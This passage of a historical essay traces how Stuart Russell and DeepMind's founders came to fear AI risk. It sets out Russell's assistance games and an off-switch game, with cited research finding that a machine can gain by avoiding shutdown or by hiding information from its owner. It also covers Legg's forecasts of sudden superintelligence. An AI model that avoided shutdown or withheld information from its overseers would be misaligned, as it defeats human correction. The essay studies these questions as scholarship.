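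UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons collapsed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November after Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the 128 members couldn't agree to negotiate a binding ban. An expert group will instead work on a text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

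## Stuart Russell's own account and the records around it

Most of the evidence about how Stuart Russell came to fear AI is his own testimony, in a book and many interviews. He tells much the same story each time, but some of the dates conflict. He had also encountered the network's ideas before he began warning about AI, which is another reason to check his memory against slides, textbooks and grants.

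Russell grew up in England and took a computing course as a schoolboy, partly to get out of compulsory rugby. He studied physics at Oxford, finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, and then joined the faculty at Berkeley. In de Quetteville's newspaper interview *Will AI rule the world?*, he said he had read a lot of science fiction as a child, so he was not greatly shocked to find that his own field might endanger humanity.

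### From a comic novel to the Paris Metro

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on controlling AI, Russell traces his first doubts to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, which he read soon after moving to Berkeley. In the novel, a young critic asks a panel of famous literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them, and the question causes consternation. Russell thought the leaders of AI would have the same trouble with the question "What if you succeed?"

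He and Peter Norvig asked that question in the last section of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell dates the first edition to 1995, while Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) gives 1994. Either way, it came out at least five years before the Singularity Institute opened. Russell says the section mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. Later editions retell the scene from Lodge, so he didn't invent the connection for the 2019 book.

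In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture". In February 2014 he told GiveWell that it gave him the impression that most AI researchers weren't interested in the long-term effects of their work. He was recalling events from about 15 years earlier, and he had some reason to stress a long-standing interest in those effects to people who advised donors. But it would be an odd story to invent, since it ends with his colleagues ignoring the subject.

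The early question looks independent. Nothing connects it to the Extropians, and a novel about literary critics explains it well enough. But Russell was asking what would happen, and didn't yet say it would probably be bad.

Russell writes that by 2013 he had become convinced this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he gave a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, which he describes as the first time he tried out his ideas in public. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people invent faster-than-light travel, superior aliens arrive, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose superintelligent AI and warned that it was "perhaps the last event in human history".

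Russell had raised the question before Dulwich, which was at most the first time he tried the argument on people outside the field. According to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2013), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, he moderated a panel on it at an AI conference in Beijing on 9 August. His slides for the panel, *Future of AI*, already contain the line about the last event in human history and a reference to I. J. Good's 1965 paper.

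The earlier date matters because the earliest dated record of Russell's alarm also shows him in contact with the network. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) lists the speakers as Russell, Henry Kautz, Bryson herself, Anders Sandberg and Sebastian Thrun. Sandberg worked at Bostrom's institute and had posted to the Extropians list for years. Russell had organized the panel, so he presumably knew of Sandberg's work before August.

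Accounts differ on the date of the most famous part of the story. Russell was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that the purpose of AI is to improve the quality of human experience. But a machine doesn't know what that quality consists of, so it should stay uncertain about what people want. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* dates this to a winter evening in 2014. De Quetteville, writing after the 2019 book and while General Sir Nick Carter still headed the British armed forces, says it was "nearly 10 years ago". That would make it 2012 at the latest.

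Russell held a visiting chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Stuart Russell*, and he was still living there in April 2014. The first months of 2014 fit his account best, though "nearly 10 years" would then be a generous rounding. GiveWell's notes of 28 February also fit this timing. They cover how hard it is to write down what people value, and why teaching a machine through rewards may fail too, but not the idea that the machine should be uncertain about its objective. Russell may not have had the idea yet, or he may have been keeping it to himself, since he told de Quetteville that he "tucked it away".

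If early 2014 is right, Russell was alarmed for at least several months before he thought of a remedy.

### What Russell had read and whom he had met

The third edition of the textbook came out in 2009, though its official date is 2010. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes that edition's section on the risks of AI. The section covers five dangers, such as unemployment, in a paragraph or two each, then discusses the possible end of the human race for three and a half pages.

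Russell and Norvig describe three ways this could happen. A machine could be wrong about the world, like a missile defense system that detects a nonexistent attack and strikes back. It could have the wrong utility function, the formula that scores how good each outcome is. For example, a machine designed to minimize human suffering would do best by killing everyone, since people always find some way to suffer. Or it could learn behavior its designers never intended. Russell and Norvig also quote Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, warn, citing Steve Omohundro, that even a chess program might be dangerous, and summarize a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky on designing friendly AI.

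Norvig, who had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2007, may have brought Yudkowsky into the book. But Russell very likely read those pages before putting his name to them, so he would have known some of the network's arguments about four years before he says he became convinced. He partly admits this in his own book, where he writes that by the time of the textbook's third edition many people had begun to think superhuman AI might be bad, and that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He doesn't name the outsiders there, but two of them appear in the textbook.

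A second route to concern about AI ran through Cambridge. In August 2011 Jaan Tallinn told a physics conference in Copenhagen that a superior AI would wipe people out. In Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a physicist wrote the next day of "not taking this very seriously". The philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with Tallinn and was more impressed. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price recalls that Tallinn rated his chance of dying in an AI accident as high as his chance of dying from heart disease or cancer.

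Price introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, and the three agreed to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its website went up in June 2012, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*. Bostrom was a lead investigator on the project, and *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* reports that his institute gave the project the highest priority. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* names Bostrom and Max Tegmark among the project's first outside advisers.

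Russell joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later. The center's undated *Advisory Board additions* announces him together with Peter Singer, the philosopher whom de Garis had once tried to interest in artilects. GiveWell listed Russell as a board member on 28 February 2014. He most likely joined early that year, after the Beijing panel. If so, the center recruited him because he was already worried.

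GiveWell's notes, the most revealing of these documents, mention Bostrom's paperclip argument several months before *Superintelligence* was published. They present it as an objection both to writing a machine's values by hand and to teaching them through rewards. GiveWell compiled the notes, and one of its interviewers may have raised the example first. But the notes also recommend talking to Bostrom and to the computer scientists Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman and Murray Shanahan, and they list nobody from MIRI. They describe the people who had worried earlier as science fiction writers and a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked "strong technical credentials", and Russell seems not to have wanted to belong to that fringe, even though he took Bostrom seriously.

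His contacts with the network multiplied after that. Moss (2014) reported on 6 May that Russell, Tegmark and Stephen Hawking, all advisers to the Cambridge center, had joined the physicist Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the risks of AI. In December Russell argued online that a convincing argument that AI might end the human race is reason enough to act, even without proof that it will. He added that the arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and others remained largely unchallenged, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

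In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter and was the first to sign it. The letter, which the Future of Life Institute published, recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. Thousands of people signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Elon Musk, the 37th signatory, paid for grants, and about 300 research groups had applied by the end of March. Russell wrote the accompanying research agenda with Daniel Dewey, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Tegmark. Russell was inside the network's middle boundary by July, when Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, described him as a board member of the Future of Life Institute and one of its grant recipients.

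Russell has been open about what he owed to these people. He told Quanta Magazine in March 2015 that "the community has gradually refined its arguments" over the previous few years. He was most convinced by the argument about a machine that is very good at pursuing a goal that isn't quite right, which he illustrated with Bostrom's paperclip example.

He also pointed to progress in AI, including a DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games better than people using only the screen and the score. He said that a newborn baby who did that would seem possessed. The program can't have convinced him by August 2013, because DeepMind first described it that December. The sudden improvement in image recognition in 2012 is a better candidate. Faster progress would make an old question feel urgent whether or not he had read Yudkowsky, but it wouldn't supply an argument about badly chosen goals.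 The documents can't show how much each contributed, but they do rule out treating Russell's later urgency as independent of the network.

### A machine that has to find out what people want

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People give a machine an objective, and it pursues that objective as well as it can. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved. He argues that chess programs have been safe so far only because they are not capable enough to try bribing the referee.

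In early 2020, he told the Carnegie Council about a more ordinary failure. Programmers usually train an image classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Google learned that some are much worse than others when its software labeled a human being as a gorilla. With about 20,000 categories of object, there are 20,000 × 20,000, or 400 million, possible confusions, and nobody has written down how bad each one is. A machine designed to be uncertain about this would sometimes refuse to label a picture, or would ask which of two errors was worse. Russell said that no such learning algorithm existed yet.

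His general remedy is what he calls an assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The game has two players, a person and a machine, who both receive the same reward. How large the reward is depends on the person's preferences, written θ. The person knows θ, and the machine starts with only a probability for each value it might have. When the machine sees the person take an action *a*, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

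P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / P(a)

Suppose a household robot assigns a 50% chance to its owner wanting coffee in the morning. It expects her to grind beans on 90% of mornings if she wants coffee and on 10% if she doesn't, perhaps because she has guests. After seeing her grind beans once, it should raise its estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If she grinds beans again the next morning, the estimate rises to about 98.8%. The robot shares her reward, so it starts making coffee for her instead of wanting a cup for itself.

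In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a goal from behavior. He and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000. When Quanta asked him in 2015 where a machine could get human values from, he answered with inverse reinforcement learning.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell used a small assistance game to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide. She knows whether the action is good, and she will stop the machine if it isn't.

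| | Good action (60%) | Bad action (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | -10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the owner prevents the bad outcome and permits the good one. The machine leaves the switch alone because the owner has information it lacks, not because it has a separate goal of obeying her. With a fixed objective, it would have an incentive to disable the switch, since it can't achieve anything while it is off.

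This depends on the owner knowing what is good for her. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, and the machine thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half. The expected values are then

waiting: 10p(1 - e) - 10(1 - p)e = 10p - 10e

acting: 10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10

Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 - *p*, meaning the owner is less likely to be wrong than the machine. In the example, the machine would defer to an owner with an error rate of up to 40%. If it became as confident about an action as the robot is about coffee after two mornings, that limit would fall to about 1.2%.

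The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the machine learns. Russell replies that it should never learn everything. He told Pocketmags that a key part of his insight in Paris was that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives "is permanent". But the machine has to be designed to stay uncertain about the right things. Ryan Carey, writing for MIRI in 2017, showed that if programmers wrongly specify which preferences the machine considers possible, the machine can become confident of a wrong answer and lose its reason to obey the switch.

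In the simple game the person also knows everything that matters, but real owners often won't. Suppose a warning light comes on before dangerous actions, but a harmless fault that only the machine can detect also sets it off. Three in four warnings are real. An owner who sees the light expects 0.25 × 10 - 0.75 × 10, or -5, from letting the machine go on, so she sensibly stops it. If the machine knows that the harmless fault set off the light this time, it gets 0 by waiting for her decision and 10 by ignoring her.

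Garber and colleagues, including Russell, studied this kind of situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They proved that even when the person is perfectly rational and the machine has exactly the same goals, the machine sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected reward, but a limited channel can make the machine defer less often than no channel at all.

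In another 2024 paper, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell found that a machine unsure of a person's preferences may have a reason to hide information from her. If she decides only by immediate results, her choice without the information can reveal more about her preferences. This particular reason disappears if she can tell the machine her preferences directly.

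These results weaken the claim that a machine's uncertainty guarantees it will let people switch it off, at least for machines that know a lot their owners don't. Russell co-wrote both papers, so he helped publish evidence against his own theory. In 2020 he had told the Carnegie Council that he didn't know whether the theory was the final solution.

### Was the idea new?

Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wanted a machine that would keep its good goals as it rewrote its own code, long after people could no longer check it. The machine in an assistance game can do without good goals of its own as long as a person keeps giving it evidence and can still say no. The theory barely addresses machines that rewrite themselves, although Russell was interested in that problem too. He told Quanta Magazine that it would be fairly easy to prove that the Atari program could never change its goal,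 but much harder for a machine that could physically reach whatever displays its score.

The two approaches still have more in common than their names suggest. In 2001 Yudkowsky already wanted a machine to treat its goals as guesses and what its programmers told it as evidence about those goals. In 2011 Dewey, later Russell's co-author, published *Learning What to Value*, about machines that start with many possible utility functions and learn which is right. Even the 2009 textbook, discussing Yudkowsky, warns against giving a program a "static utility function", because a machine with the morals of 1800 would now be fighting to bring back slavery.

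Russell may have read one of these and forgotten it by the time the idea came to him on the Metro, as Freud forgot the essay about free association. He may also have reached the idea by himself, and no document shows which happened. He had worked on rational decisions since his doctorate and on inferring goals from behavior since 1998, so asking what a machine should do before it has finished inferring those goals was a short step for him.

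The off-switch problem came at least partly from the network. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues cite a 2015 paper by MIRI researchers and a member of Bostrom's institute on how to make a machine accept correction. But the solution came from game theory, the economics of information, and Russell's earlier research. Nobody in the network had turned the question into a two-player game and calculated when the machine gains by waiting, so Russell and his colleagues deserve credit for the formulation, even if they weren't the first to think of an uncertain machine.

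### Paying for the Berkeley center

In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with $5.55 million from Open Philanthropy and smaller grants from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy gave it about $11.4 million more in 2021. Most of the center's founding money came from the network, so it is not independent in the way that Sharkey's committee on robot weapons was.

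The grant traces back to the February 2014 conversation, which GiveWell had with Russell while investigating the effects of AI. Russell proposed a one- or two-week retreat where about a dozen researchers would work out the technical framework that the field lacked. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or the National Science Foundation would provide funding before such a framework existed. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, made the grant two and a half years after the conversation.

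Russell's concern is on record from August 2013, before the grant, so the money can't explain it. He was also a tenured professor who had written the standard AI textbook, so he didn't need to adopt a fashionable concern to get funding, and this one wasn't fashionable among AI researchers in 2013. The grant did let him hire people and train students to work on the problem.

The network benefited in return. Tallinn praised *Human Compatible* on its opening pages, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), by one of the rationalist community's best-known writers, called the book "crystallized proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". That is fair as a claim about AI safety's respectability, and Russell knew enough about AI to reject the argument for AI risk if he had found it wrong.

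## Talks, letters and investments: the founders of DeepMind

Russell had been a professor for more than twenty years before he became alarmed about AI. Shane Legg encountered the network's ideas much earlier in his career, while he was still a software engineer. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, to build AGI and then use it to work on humanity's other problems. Of the three, Legg left by far the fullest record of what he thought before the company existed.

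### Two accounts of how Legg began

Legg grew up in New Zealand, trained in mathematics and worked mostly for American AI companies. One of his bosses was Ben Goertzel, who had taken part in the Extropians list. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, Yudkowsky gave a talk at Goertzel's company in 2000 that led Legg to take superintelligence seriously.

Legg gave a different account to TIME in 2023. He said he had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer and had concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he dated this to around 2001 and explained his reasoning.

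Kurzweil had persuaded Legg that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would therefore become more valuable every year, and more people would look for them. Once people found them, computing power and data would become more valuable too, which would attract still more investment. Legg worked out that in the 2020s people would be able to train a program on more data than a human takes in over a lifetime, and he expected big things to happen then.

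The two accounts are compatible. Legg could have heard a talk in 2000 that convinced him superintelligence was possible, then learned from a book when to expect it. The Kurzweil story is better supported because Legg tells it himself, though his two interviews in one year amount to a single piece of testimony. Both accounts date from more than twenty years after the events.

The influence of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky doesn't explain why Legg became afraid. Kurzweil was an optimist, and Yudkowsky didn't become fully alarmed until late 2002. Yudkowsky's talk could have convinced Legg that superintelligence was coming, but it probably didn't make him more afraid than Yudkowsky was at the time.

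### A measure of intelligence

Legg took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university in 2003, at an AI institute near Lugano, Switzerland. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which combines a method for predicting any computable sequence with a rule for choosing actions. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to behave as well as possible in every setting where a general agent can. However, it can't be built because it needs infinite computing power.

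Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, used the same mathematics to define what makes one machine more intelligent than another. He scored an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ with a limited total reward. V is the agent's expected reward there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about 1 in a million. A program that plays one complicated game brilliantly therefore gets very little credit for it. To score well, an agent has to succeed at many simple tasks and then at harder ones.

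The measure has problems, which Legg later discussed with Patel. Nobody can compute K exactly, and its value depends on which computer runs the programs. Legg had no neutral way to choose the computer, so he came to think that human intelligence was the most natural standard.

Still, the formula let Legg treat superintelligence as something to define and study, and it includes nothing about people. A machine scores well by collecting reward, whatever the reward is for, so a paperclip maximizer could score very highly. Anyone who worked with AIXI for five years could have noticed this without Yudkowsky's help. Legg's fear may have begun that way, but no document from those years shows it.

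In the last chapter Legg argued that superintelligent machines were possible in practice. He compared the wires on a microchip with axons, the fibers that carry signals between brain cells. The wires were 20 times thinner and carried signals 4 million times faster. He then estimated the brain's capacity from its connections, each of which can carry about 100 signals a second:

10¹⁴ × 100 = 10¹⁶ operations per second.

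He cited Moravec and Kurzweil for this figure, and de Garis published much the same estimate that year. The world's fastest supercomputer was then about ten times slower. Legg thought that if the estimate was 100 times too low, a powerful enough machine would take another ten years.

Legg called superintelligence "almost taboo" among researchers. He argued that if there was even a small chance of building superintelligent machines in the foreseeable future, people should start thinking seriously about the consequences, which would be "immense". The chapter's final section is about whether building them is a good idea.

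Legg's thesis is the earliest firmly dated sign of his concern, and by then he knew that other people shared it. The thesis mentions small conferences on AGI and on the safety of powerful machine intelligence. He was probably thinking of events like the Memphis conference three months earlier, where de Garis presented his idea of an artilect war.

The Swiss National Science Foundation funded Legg's research, and he thanked nobody from the Singularity Institute. *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009), a notice for one of Legg's talks, reports that he won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian namesake after he finished the research. The prize puts him inside the network's middle boundary from about 2008, but it rewarded work he had already done.

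### Betting on one horse

In 2009 Legg criticized the Singularity Institute's strategy on his blog. As he understood it, the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could produce something safe. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it was almost certain to fail.

Legg wanted the institute to behave more like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and find new ones. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. When one team began to make serious progress, the institute would focus mainly on making that team's design as safe as possible.

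By this point Legg clearly knew the institute's arguments well. He shared its aim of making AGI safe but disagreed about how to do it.

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting of the transhumanist group UKH+, chaired by David Wood. Earlier that month Wood (2009), in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, had summarized a talk by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. Legg's audience therefore overlapped with the network's.

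In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, Wood (2009) described the last of Legg's 43 slides. Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for networks that learn in layers, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Many groups would then be working on AGI modeled on the brain. Those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a desktop. Wood thought that an almost human-level program, moved onto one of these machines, might suddenly become superintelligent, with unpredictable consequences. Legg expected there would still be no practical theory of friendly AI.

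Legg had some evidence that general learning programs were improving. One of them, a simplified version of AIXI that ordinary computers could run, had learned tic-tac-toe and a simple form of Pac-Man without any built-in strategy. But the systems that became powerful in the early 2020s were language models trained on huge amounts of text, and they owed less to neuroscience than Legg had expected. He was right that nobody would have a practical theory of friendly AI by then.

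The Halloween scenario is a problem for Legg's own strategy. He wanted to do most of the safety work after a team had made serious progress, which would work only if there were enough time between that progress and superintelligence. In the scenario, the last step might take only as long as moving a program to a bigger computer. One reader commented under Wood's report that people could probably create friendly AI only after they understood AGI, which was "possibly too late".

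### "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

In 2011 a LessWrong member emailed AI researchers questions about risk and published Legg's answers on the site. Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

Asked for the probability that badly made AI would lead to human extinction, he answered that it depended on the definition, since he expected humanity to die out eventually. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged suffering unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently".

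Legg was less sure than Yudkowsky that AI would improve itself rapidly. He expected the builders of a human-level machine to make it significantly more capable before it started improving itself. Self-improvement, in his words, "could be very fast, could be impossible". This sequence partly answers the objection to his strategy, because people scaling up a machine themselves can stop to check it. He also called whether to make AI safe first a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody could properly secure a machine before knowing how it would work.

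Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he also worried that raising it could be dangerous. If large companies and governments started to panic in secret, he wrote, the result might be an arms race.

By 2011 Legg had known some of the network's ideas for about eleven years, so the interview is good evidence of what he feared but not of where his fears came from. He told Patel that he had been worried "well before DeepMind", and the thesis and the blog post support this. He also said that he had known Anthropic's Dario Amodei since about 2005 and had talked with him about AGI safety on and off, but this is too vague to date the start of his concern.

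Legg got the idea of superintelligence from Yudkowsky, from a book that the network was also reading, or most likely from both, so he did not arrive at it independently. His fear may have come partly from his own work on AIXI, but the network is the likelier source because he had spent years close to people who discussed the danger. Nobody can now show that he would have become afraid without the network. It had much less influence on his measure of intelligence and his proposed strategy.

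Legg then passed the concern on to other people. He often brought up AGI and its risks when interviewing job applicants, to see whether they could cope with ideas that many people found "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

Hiring people to work on the problem was harder. DeepMind's first safety researcher, in about 2013, had already published on AGI safety but would only work on it part-time, because he feared giving up his other research would damage his career. DeepMind was three years old by then, so it had put safety in the background, much as Legg's blog post recommended.

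### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis was interested in AI before the Extropians had a mailing list. In 1988, before he was a teenager, he wrote an Othello program for his Amiga computer that beat his younger brother, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*. He had been a chess prodigy, and he later took a doctorate in neuroscience to prepare for building AGI. None of this shows that he was worried about AI.

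Mallaby (2026) drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind. Mallaby judges that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" and presents him as a scientist who wanted to use AGI to understand reality more deeply than Newton or Einstein had.

Hassabis also identified with Ender Wiggin, the hero of Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*. Ender is a gifted boy, and the army uses games to train him to fight an alien species. He believes his final battle is another exercise and learns afterwards that he has destroyed almost the entire species. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was attracted by the chance to play a decisive part in an encounter between two kinds of intelligence, though the story can also be read as a warning about clever people who don't know what they are doing.

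The novel did influence how Hassabis thought about safety. He imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research center to work only on creating superintelligence safely. The idea combined Ender's space station with the Manhattan Project. Joy had used the Manhattan Project as a warning, but Hassabis saw it as a model for keeping a dangerous technology in responsible hands.

Mallaby calls this a "singleton" scenario, meaning that a single project would stay in control. The word comes from Bostrom, but Mallaby uses it in his own narration, written long after Bostrom had made it familiar, so it isn't evidence of where Hassabis got the plan. It would be useful evidence of the network's influence if Hassabis himself had used it before 2010.

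Hassabis met Legg in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, and Mallaby says a lecture Legg gave that year played a part in the story. Legg was open about his fears. The notice for his Halloween talk included the question of whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea, and he ended the talk by describing a nightmare. Hassabis almost certainly heard about the danger while planning a company with him.

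Hassabis may have thought about AI risk earlier, but this is a guess. He had read so much science fiction that he had probably come across dangerous machines, and he had planned since his teens to build AGI, which gave him plenty of time to wonder about the results. The testimony that might support this guess comes from interviews he gave while running Google's AI research, when he had good reason to want to seem careful from the start.

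Mallaby's judgment is about whether Hassabis belonged to the crowd, not whether he came to the concern independently. Hassabis could have stayed out of the crowd and still gotten the concern from it secondhand, through Legg. His ambition to build AGI was his own, and his picture of a secluded research center probably was too. But there is no good evidence that he feared AGI before he met Legg, so he doesn't count as an independent arrival.

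Hassabis's plan depended on having no serious rivals. In 2015 Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at Musk's company SpaceX, heard its plans, and then helped set up OpenAI. Hassabis thought they had double-crossed him. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and companies rushed to compete with it, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime." This was close to the arms race Legg had feared in 2011, although companies were competing openly instead of panicking in secret.

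### Mustafa Suleyman

Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, came to AI from activism. He left Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counseling service for young Muslims, and later worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. In these jobs he dealt with people whom institutions had neglected, and he did not need a theory of superintelligence to ask who would control a powerful technology and whom it would hurt.

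At DeepMind, Suleyman pursued that question more persistently than his co-founders did. In Mallaby's history, he is the most eager to press Google to accept a board to oversee ethics and safety. This account is more believable because Mallaby's main source was Hassabis, who is now estranged from Suleyman and had little reason to flatter him. But Suleyman also talked to Mallaby and could have made the case for himself.

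Suleyman's 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, covers AI and synthetic biology and warns that both will spread to people governments can't control. It also predicts that job losses will reduce the tax revenue governments depend on. Suleyman is closer here to Joy than to Yudkowsky, since most of the harm he describes comes from how people use the technology or from the disruption it causes. The book appeared nine years after the 2014 cut-off, so it doesn't establish what he feared when he helped start DeepMind.

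Suleyman's concern with governance and social harm very probably has independent roots in his earlier work. It only partly overlaps with concern about AI risk, since an activist can see that a technology will put people out of work without believing that it might escape human control. There is no record that Suleyman held that more specific fear before he met his co-founder Legg, and he may have got it from him. Suleyman therefore counts as independent only for the broader concern.

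### The Summit and the first investors

In 2010 the founders needed money to build AGI, a goal that most AI researchers considered absurd. The Singularity Summit was one of the few places where they could mention it without embarrassment, and Hassabis and Legg both spoke there that year. The Summit was scheduled for 14 and 15 August in San Francisco, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), a call for volunteers.

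Hagey writes that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, and $2.25 million of investment followed. That was more than twenty times what Thiel had given the Singularity Institute in 2006. Whatever Yudkowsky intended, his introduction helped to start a company that built AI much faster than his institute did. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky fits Hagey's account of the introduction.

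Thiel's own motives for investing seem to have had little to do with AI risk. In Mallaby's account, he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few other investors would have backed it. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because the company had become too expensive and, in his opinion, too mainstream. If he had been investing to keep superintelligence safe, DeepMind's wider acceptance would hardly have put him off.

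Jaan Tallinn, who had been afraid of AI since he read Yudkowsky, bought a stake later. If any of the early investors brought the network's concern along with the money, it was probably him. But Legg had written his thesis, criticized the institute's strategy and described his Halloween scenario before DeepMind took money from anyone, so the investments cannot have been the origin of his fear.

The order is less clear for Hassabis and Suleyman, because neither left a dated statement of concern about AI from before the Summit. But the investments are poor evidence of what they believed. Founders take money from whoever will invest, and investors back companies they expect to succeed, so they can agree on a deal while disagreeing about the risks. Nor could the investments themselves have passed on an argument, as a speech at the Summit or an email to Yudkowsky could have.

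DeepMind's founders soon ran short of money again, and Hassabis disliked having to raise it. Musk invested and boasted about the company to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, which may have helped interest Google. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

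Google bought the company in 2014 for $400 million, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*, an explainer for newcomers. That was nearly 180 times the investment that had followed Yudkowsky's introduction. The founders made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board as a condition of the sale, which suggests that Google's larger sum did not give it more influence than Thiel over their views of AI risk.

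## Archived disputes: AI researchers who argued with the Singularity Institute

Shane Legg criticized the Singularity Institute on his blog, but many of its other critics argued with it on public mailing lists. The list archives often show who first raised a point, on what day, and what each person had read by then. One of the longest arguments was with Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist whose paper the machine ethicists rejected in 2005.

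### Hibbard's proposal

In his 2001 magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard predicted that people would build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about 100 years. He didn't trust laws like Asimov's to control them, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes as a lawyer would.

Hibbard wanted to give machines something like love. Engineers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recognizer into a much more capable machine as the source of its rewards. That machine would learn whatever behavior made people happy, and would also learn to predict their future happiness so that it could plan ahead. Hibbard saw that a machine that maximized average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each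 person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

Hibbard's column came out in February 2001, about half a year after the institute opened, so its date doesn't rule out the institute as a source. But the column discussed Kurzweil, Joy and Moravec and mentioned nobody from the institute. Yudkowsky didn't release *Creating Friendly AI* until that June. In the April preface to a book-length draft, *Götterdämmerung* (Hibbard, 2001), Hibbard thanked 13 people for their help, and none of them was a founder of the institute.

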